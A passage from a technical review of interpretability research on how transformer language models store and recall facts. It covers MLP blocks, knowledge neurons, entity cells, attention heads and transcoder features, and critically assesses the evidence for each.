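$$1 - c\,\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{m d}}$$

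for some constant $c$. Retrieval therefore stays reliable until $F \log F$ is comparable to $md$, which is roughly the number of weights. Any memory with a fixed number of bits per weight needs at least that many weights, up to a constant factor. So the number of facts can grow almost in proportion to the number of weights, and a wide enough block can store far more facts than it has neurons. Garcia and colleagues note that accounts which put facts in individual neurons, including the "knowledge neurons" hypothesis, imply a lower capacity.

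They also edited facts in a one-layer transformer that had learned who wrote which books. They changed 10% of the facts, trained a new MLP block on the revised list, and replaced the entire original block with it. The edited model scored 0.999 on a measure that combines successful edits, paraphrases and unchanged facts, while the best existing editing method scored 0.550.

These are small models with synthetic facts, and trained language models may store facts differently. The paper proves that, under a mild condition, any MLP block can be rewritten as a sum over stored examples. But this algebraic result would also hold for a block with one neuron for each fact, so it does not show that real blocks spread facts over their neurons. However, *Moir* cautions that in ordinary models the weights that recall facts are "highly entangled" with those for abilities such as code and mathematics.

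If real MLP blocks work like the constructed ones, "the MLP block in layer 17" could be a correct but very coarse location for the Space Needle fact. The same block would store many other facts, and no subset of its weights would belong to the Space Needle alone. A pair of directions, $k$ for the subject and $v$ for the city, would distinguish this fact from the others. ROME's update has the same form, which may be why it can change one fact without identifying the neurons that store it.

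## Where facts are stored: claims about neurons, heads and learned features

An MLP block at one token position is a coarse address for a fact, so researchers have looked for more exact ones in single neurons, attention heads and dictionary features. Some of their answers seem to conflict, but they often concern different steps of recall. To complete "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model has to do at least three things:

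1. Detect the entity, by recognising that "The", "Space", "Need" and "le" together name one particular building.
2. Retrieve the attribute, by getting from that building to Seattle.
3. Move the attribute to the last token, where the model gives its answer.

Disrupting any of these steps can make the model lose the fact, but only retrieval requires the model to have stored it.

### Knowledge neurons

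Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, introduced the idea that a few MLP neurons express each fact. They studied BERT, which fills in a masked word, so their prompts had a gap where the answer belonged. They scored the neurons at the gap by raising each one's activation from 0 to its normal value $\bar w$ and adding up the gradient of the right answer's probability $P$ along the way:

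$$\operatorname{Attr}(w) = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha = P(\bar w) - P(0)$$

The last step follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus if only this neuron changes. The score is then how much the answer's probability would drop if the neuron were set to zero.

Dai and colleagues kept the neurons above a threshold. According to *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), they then kept only those shared by a certain percentage of the prompts for the same fact, which should remove neurons that respond to the wording of a single prompt. Suppressing the remaining neurons made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

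The method partly guarantees that result, because it selects neurons whose removal lowers the answer's probability. The result shows that these neurons influence the answer, but they could do so at any of the three steps.

Earlier work had found that neurons in MLP blocks respond to shallow patterns, such as periods of time that end with the letter "a". Dai and colleagues claimed that the blocks also store facts, such as that Canada's capital is Ottawa. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) disputes the second claim. A neuron that raises the probability of "Ottawa" after "Canada's capital is" may only reflect how often those words occur together. Suppressing the neuron would lower that probability in either case, so suppression can't distinguish a stored fact from a familiar phrase.

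### The same neurons for nearly every fact

If knowledge neurons store separate facts, prompts about Paris and Jupiter should depend on different neurons. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) tested this with 20 prompts in GPT-2 small, examining only the last of its 12 MLP blocks. Eight neurons each ranked among the 20 with the highest attribution for 16 to 19 of the prompts. Dai and colleagues' filter would not remove such neurons by itself, because it keeps neurons that recur across prompts for the same fact, and a neuron that matters for every fact will recur too.

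Zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8.0 percentage points. The probability rose on 17 prompts, hardly changed on two and fell on one. Balogh also copied these neurons' activations from a prompt about one country's capital into a prompt about another's. The capital did not transfer in any of the five attempts, though he acknowledges that five are too few to prove much.

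His explanation is that many of these neurons adjust an existing prediction. For example, before the last block, the residual stream for "In 1969, astronauts landed on the" already favours "moon". Several of the neurons push the output towards common words like "the" and "in", so removing them leaves more probability for the answer.

The increase of 8.0 points is hard to reconcile with the attribution formula. If a neuron has a positive score, zeroing it alone must lower the answer's probability. Zeroing 20 neurons together could still raise it if their effects interact. Or Balogh may have ranked the neurons by absolute score, which would include neurons that lower the answer's probability. He does not state which ranking he used. If he ignored the sign, he tested a different kind of neuron from the one Dai and colleagues proposed.

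Balogh also added up what the block's other neurons, about 3,040 of them, contributed on 160 factual prompts. The right answer ranked in the top ten for only 18 prompts, mostly ones where the context left few options, as in "300,000 km per second". On the prompt about the capital of France, "Paris" ranked 6,092nd. So the last block does not seem to retrieve most of these facts on its own.

But Meng and colleagues' account predicts the same thing, because it places retrieval in the middle layers, at the subject. Balogh's experiments therefore can't support his broader claim that ROME changes routing instead of stored facts. He also leaves open whether the neurons in BERT store facts, because BERT reads text in both directions.

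### Entity cells

Dai and colleagues varied the wording of one fact. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, kept the entity the same and varied which attribute the prompt mentioned, as in "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". This favours neurons that detect an entity over neurons that retrieve one of its attributes.

They measured every MLP neuron at the last token of the name and standardised its activation against 399 generic prompts. If $z$ is the standardised activation, the neuron's score is

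$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

with a tiny constant added to avoid dividing by zero. A neuron scores highly if it responds both strongly and steadily to the name. Yona and colleagues took the top neuron for each of 200 popular entities as a candidate "entity cell", and did this in seven models. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the candidates were in the first six of 28 layers.

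The suppression test multiplies a cell's activation by a negative number. With a factor of −3 on the cell for Barack Obama, a normalised score for recalling facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. In Qwen2.5-7B, 131 of the 200 cells passed a test of this kind. However, a factor of −3 not only removes the cell's normal output but also adds its opposite at three times the strength, which might disrupt recall even if the model could recall the facts without the cell. The test therefore shows that the cell has a specific influence, but not that it is necessary.

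They also tried to supply an entity that the prompt did not name. In a question such as "Who is the spouse of X?", they set the model's state at "X" to an average over many entities, then set one neuron to a value based on Obama. On 109 questions that the model could answer when given the name, the start of a right answer was among the five most likely next tokens 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% for the average alone or for another entity's neuron. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best of nine strengths for each entity.

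A single neuron more plausibly identifies Obama, and later parts of the model then retrieve his spouse, birthplace and party. This is close to how Yona and colleagues interpret their results. The neuron is unlikely to contain all those facts itself.

Some cells may detect a word instead of an entity. The method did find the same neuron for most misspellings of Obama's name, and a single neuron for "Paris" in several scripts. But in the full list, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a neuron, as do Japan and the Empire of Japan, and Troy and Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the method measures neurons at the end of the name.

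The causal results were also much weaker in most other models:

| Model | Cells that passed the suppression test (of 200) | Of those, cells that passed the injection test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Instruction tuning left the top neuron in Qwen2.5-7B unchanged for 190 of the 200 entities. Results were weaker in Qwen3-8B. OLMo's top neurons passed the injection test about as often as Qwen2.5's, but suppressing one also harmed recall for the control entity.

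Entity cells in early MLP blocks are compatible with the early attention that Choe and colleagues found in Qwen models. Attention could first gather the tokens of a name, and an MLP neuron could then detect the name.

### Recall as a sum of contributions from heads

After a model has processed the subject, it produces its answer at the last token. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied this step mainly in Pythia-2.8B, with prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They found that several kinds of component contribute to the answer independently, some using the subject ("The Colosseum") and others using the relation ("is in the country of").

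They measured how much each head adds directly to the logit of the answer. A head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so they could divide this contribution by source. For answer $a$ and a group of tokens $G$, a head contributes

$$\sum_{j \in G} A_{\text{end},\,j}\;\; w_a^\top\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $w_a$ is the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of $a$. The contributions from all the groups add up to the head's total, apart from the rescaling in layer normalisation. The method needs no auxiliary model, and it shows when one head makes two contributions that a single score would merge.

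Chughtai and colleagues call a head a subject head if its average contribution from the subject is more than ten times its contribution from the relation, and a relation head if the ratio is reversed. Heads in between are mixed heads. The factor of ten is arbitrary, so heads just on either side of the cutoff might differ little.

Subject heads extract attributes of the subject even when the prompt asks for something else. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raises "basketball". Relation heads raise many possible answers, such as the names of countries, without favouring the right one. The MLP blocks do much the same at the last token. The answer wins because it is the only candidate that both sources support, as in this example with invented numbers:

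| Source of contribution | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

A metric that only compares "Italy" with "Spain" would miss the relation heads, because their contributions to the two answers cancel. Chughtai and colleagues note a similar gap in the IOI circuit, since comparing two names does not show how the model comes to predict a name.

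Subject heads clearly move information to the last token, but they may also complete the retrieval. When Chughtai and colleagues applied one head's OV circuit directly to the model's representations of various people, it produced a sport for athletes and none for Stephen Hawking. The head's contribution to the logit is the same whether the MLP blocks had already retrieved "basketball" and the head copied it, or they had produced a richer description of Michael Jordan that the head's weights turned into "basketball".

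The source token can also be misleading, because information about the Colosseum may already have moved to "country of". The part of a mixed head's contribution that comes from the relation often favours the right answer, which suggests that this happens. The scores also count only direct contributions to the logits, so they miss heads that help by changing what later components do.

Interventions also provide some evidence for relation heads. Patching the top few did not reduce performance on average, which suggests that these heads do not depend on the subject. But the data set was small and handwritten, and it included only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's top ten.

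Chughtai and colleagues suggest that this mechanism helps explain why a model trained on "A is B" often cannot produce "B is A". Processing A makes B available for a head to extract, but the mechanism provides no route from B back to A. They describe their evidence for this explanation as indirect.

### From Dallas to Austin in features and in neurons

Answering "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" requires two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used features from a cross-layer transcoder to trace how a model answers this question. Arora and colleagues repeated the study with MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so there are circuits for the same task in both learned features and neurons.

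Arora and colleagues scored the neurons with RelP and kept the 257 that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits. From these they picked 23 that had meaningful descriptions, written by a language model, and sorted them into six groups: capital (6 neurons), state (6), Dallas (2), Texas (2), "say a capital" (4) and "say Austin" (3). The groups match the categories that Lindsey and colleagues found with features in a different model.

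The match is encouraging, but it isn't independent evidence, because Arora and colleagues already knew those categories when they chose the 23 neurons by hand. The other 234 neurons could fit a different account. The neurons' descriptions also fit the group names only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. One of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un".

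Arithmetic provides a check that depends less on choosing neurons by their descriptions. Earlier work with transcoder features had shown that models track the last digit of a sum. Using 10,000 addition problems, Arora and colleagues looked for neurons whose attribution scores separated sums with a given last digit from all other sums. For each of the ten digits, they found a neuron whose scores ranked pairs of problems consistently at least 90% of the time. They still selected the best of many neurons, but they used a numerical criterion.

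The researchers tested the Dallas circuit by multiplying the activations in one group by a number between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" could change the model's top answer in a way that matched the group's name. For instance, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. These results are better evidence than the matching labels, although the researchers selected one multiplier for each group.

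They then took a "say a capital" neuron and varied it on 50 questions of the same kind. For most questions, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". Because the same neuron had this effect for many states, it can't contain the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. Like the relation heads in Pythia, it helps determine what kind of answer the model gives.

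The circuit therefore has no single node for either fact. If the Dallas group activates the Texas group, the connection between them stores the fact that Dallas is in Texas. The same would be true of a graph of features with the same groups. Finer nodes make the reasoning steps easier to follow, but a fact can still be a relation between nodes rather than the content of one node.

Arora and colleagues also removed 12 neurons by hand because they were active on every data set and at many tokens. Balogh had the same problem with neurons that score highly for nearly every fact. Leaving such neurons out makes a circuit easier to read, but the model may still need them to give the answer.

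### Features for facts that change with time

Some questions have different answers in different years, so the model has to retrieve the attribute for the right date. In *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026) looked for transcoder features involved in this retrieval, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. They built graphs for questions about sport, politics and culture from 2020 to 2024 and compared the features active at the year tokens.

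In layers 4 to 7, 31 features were active for every year, with descriptions such as "four-digit numbers representing years". Each year also had about 40 features that were reliably active for it. Some of these connect a date with events or people. For example, one in layer 7 responds to text about the coronavirus pandemic.

To test the 31 general features, Govindan and colleagues added 1 to each activation and multiplied the result by −2. Like the negative factors for entity cells, this operation, which they call ablation, reverses the signal instead of just removing it. They then compared the model's answer when the question states a year with its answer when the question uses a relative phrase such as "most recently".

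For 2020, the probability of the relative answer minus that of the dated answer rose from −0.052 to +0.035. Doing the same to 31 random features changed it only to −0.048. So the general features affect whether the model uses the date.

But the disruption did more than make the model ignore the year. The model's F1 score, which measures how well its answers match the expected ones, fell from 0.908 to 0.381, below the 0.514 it scored on the relative version of the question. Other answers, neither dated nor relative, had become more likely. Disrupting the random features also lowered the score, to 0.736. Disrupting a smaller set of features, those that link years to events, did less damage to the answers and still made the model favour the relative answer.

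Amplifying a year's features tests more directly whether those features can select the right fact. The researchers asked questions that gave the year in relative terms and multiplied that year's features by about five. Depending on the year, this closed only 18% to 59% of the gap in F1 score between these questions and ones that state the year. The researchers suggest several reasons for the partial effect, including that they amplified the features at nearly every token and left the relative phrase in the prompt. The transcoders also covered only MLP blocks, so the study could not show how attention uses the date.

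The effects extended beyond dates in Qwen3-4B, where disrupting the general features made a large difference to commonsense and mathematics questions. It made no difference to those questions in Gemma and Llama 3.2 1B. Even in Gemma, the results suggest that these features help to select a fact rather than store one. The feature for 2020 is useful for many questions about that year, but their answers have little else in common.

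### Addresses for a fact

The units differ in which step of recall they describe, as well as in size:

| Unit | Address for a fact | Step | Intervention | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP block | Middle layers, at the last token of the subject | Retrieval, possibly detection | Restoring clean outputs, editing weights | Holds many facts, and edits also work away from the traced layer |
| Knowledge neuron | A few neurons where the model gives the answer | Unclear | Suppressing or amplifying the neurons | Influence on the answer does not establish storage |
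| Entity cell | One early neuron, at the last token of the name | Detection | Reversing the neuron, or activating it without the name | Identifies an entity, not a fact, and works best in one model family |
| Head divided by source token | Heads that read the subject and the relation from the last token | Movement, possibly retrieval | Patching relation heads; most evidence is direct contributions to logits | A token may hold information copied from elsewhere |
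| Group of neurons in a circuit | Connections between groups, such as Dallas and Texas | All three | Multiplying the activations in a group | Researchers choose and name the groups by hand |
| Transcoder feature for a date | Features that select the answer for a year | Selection during retrieval | Reversing or amplifying the features | Amplifying them only partly selects the right answer |
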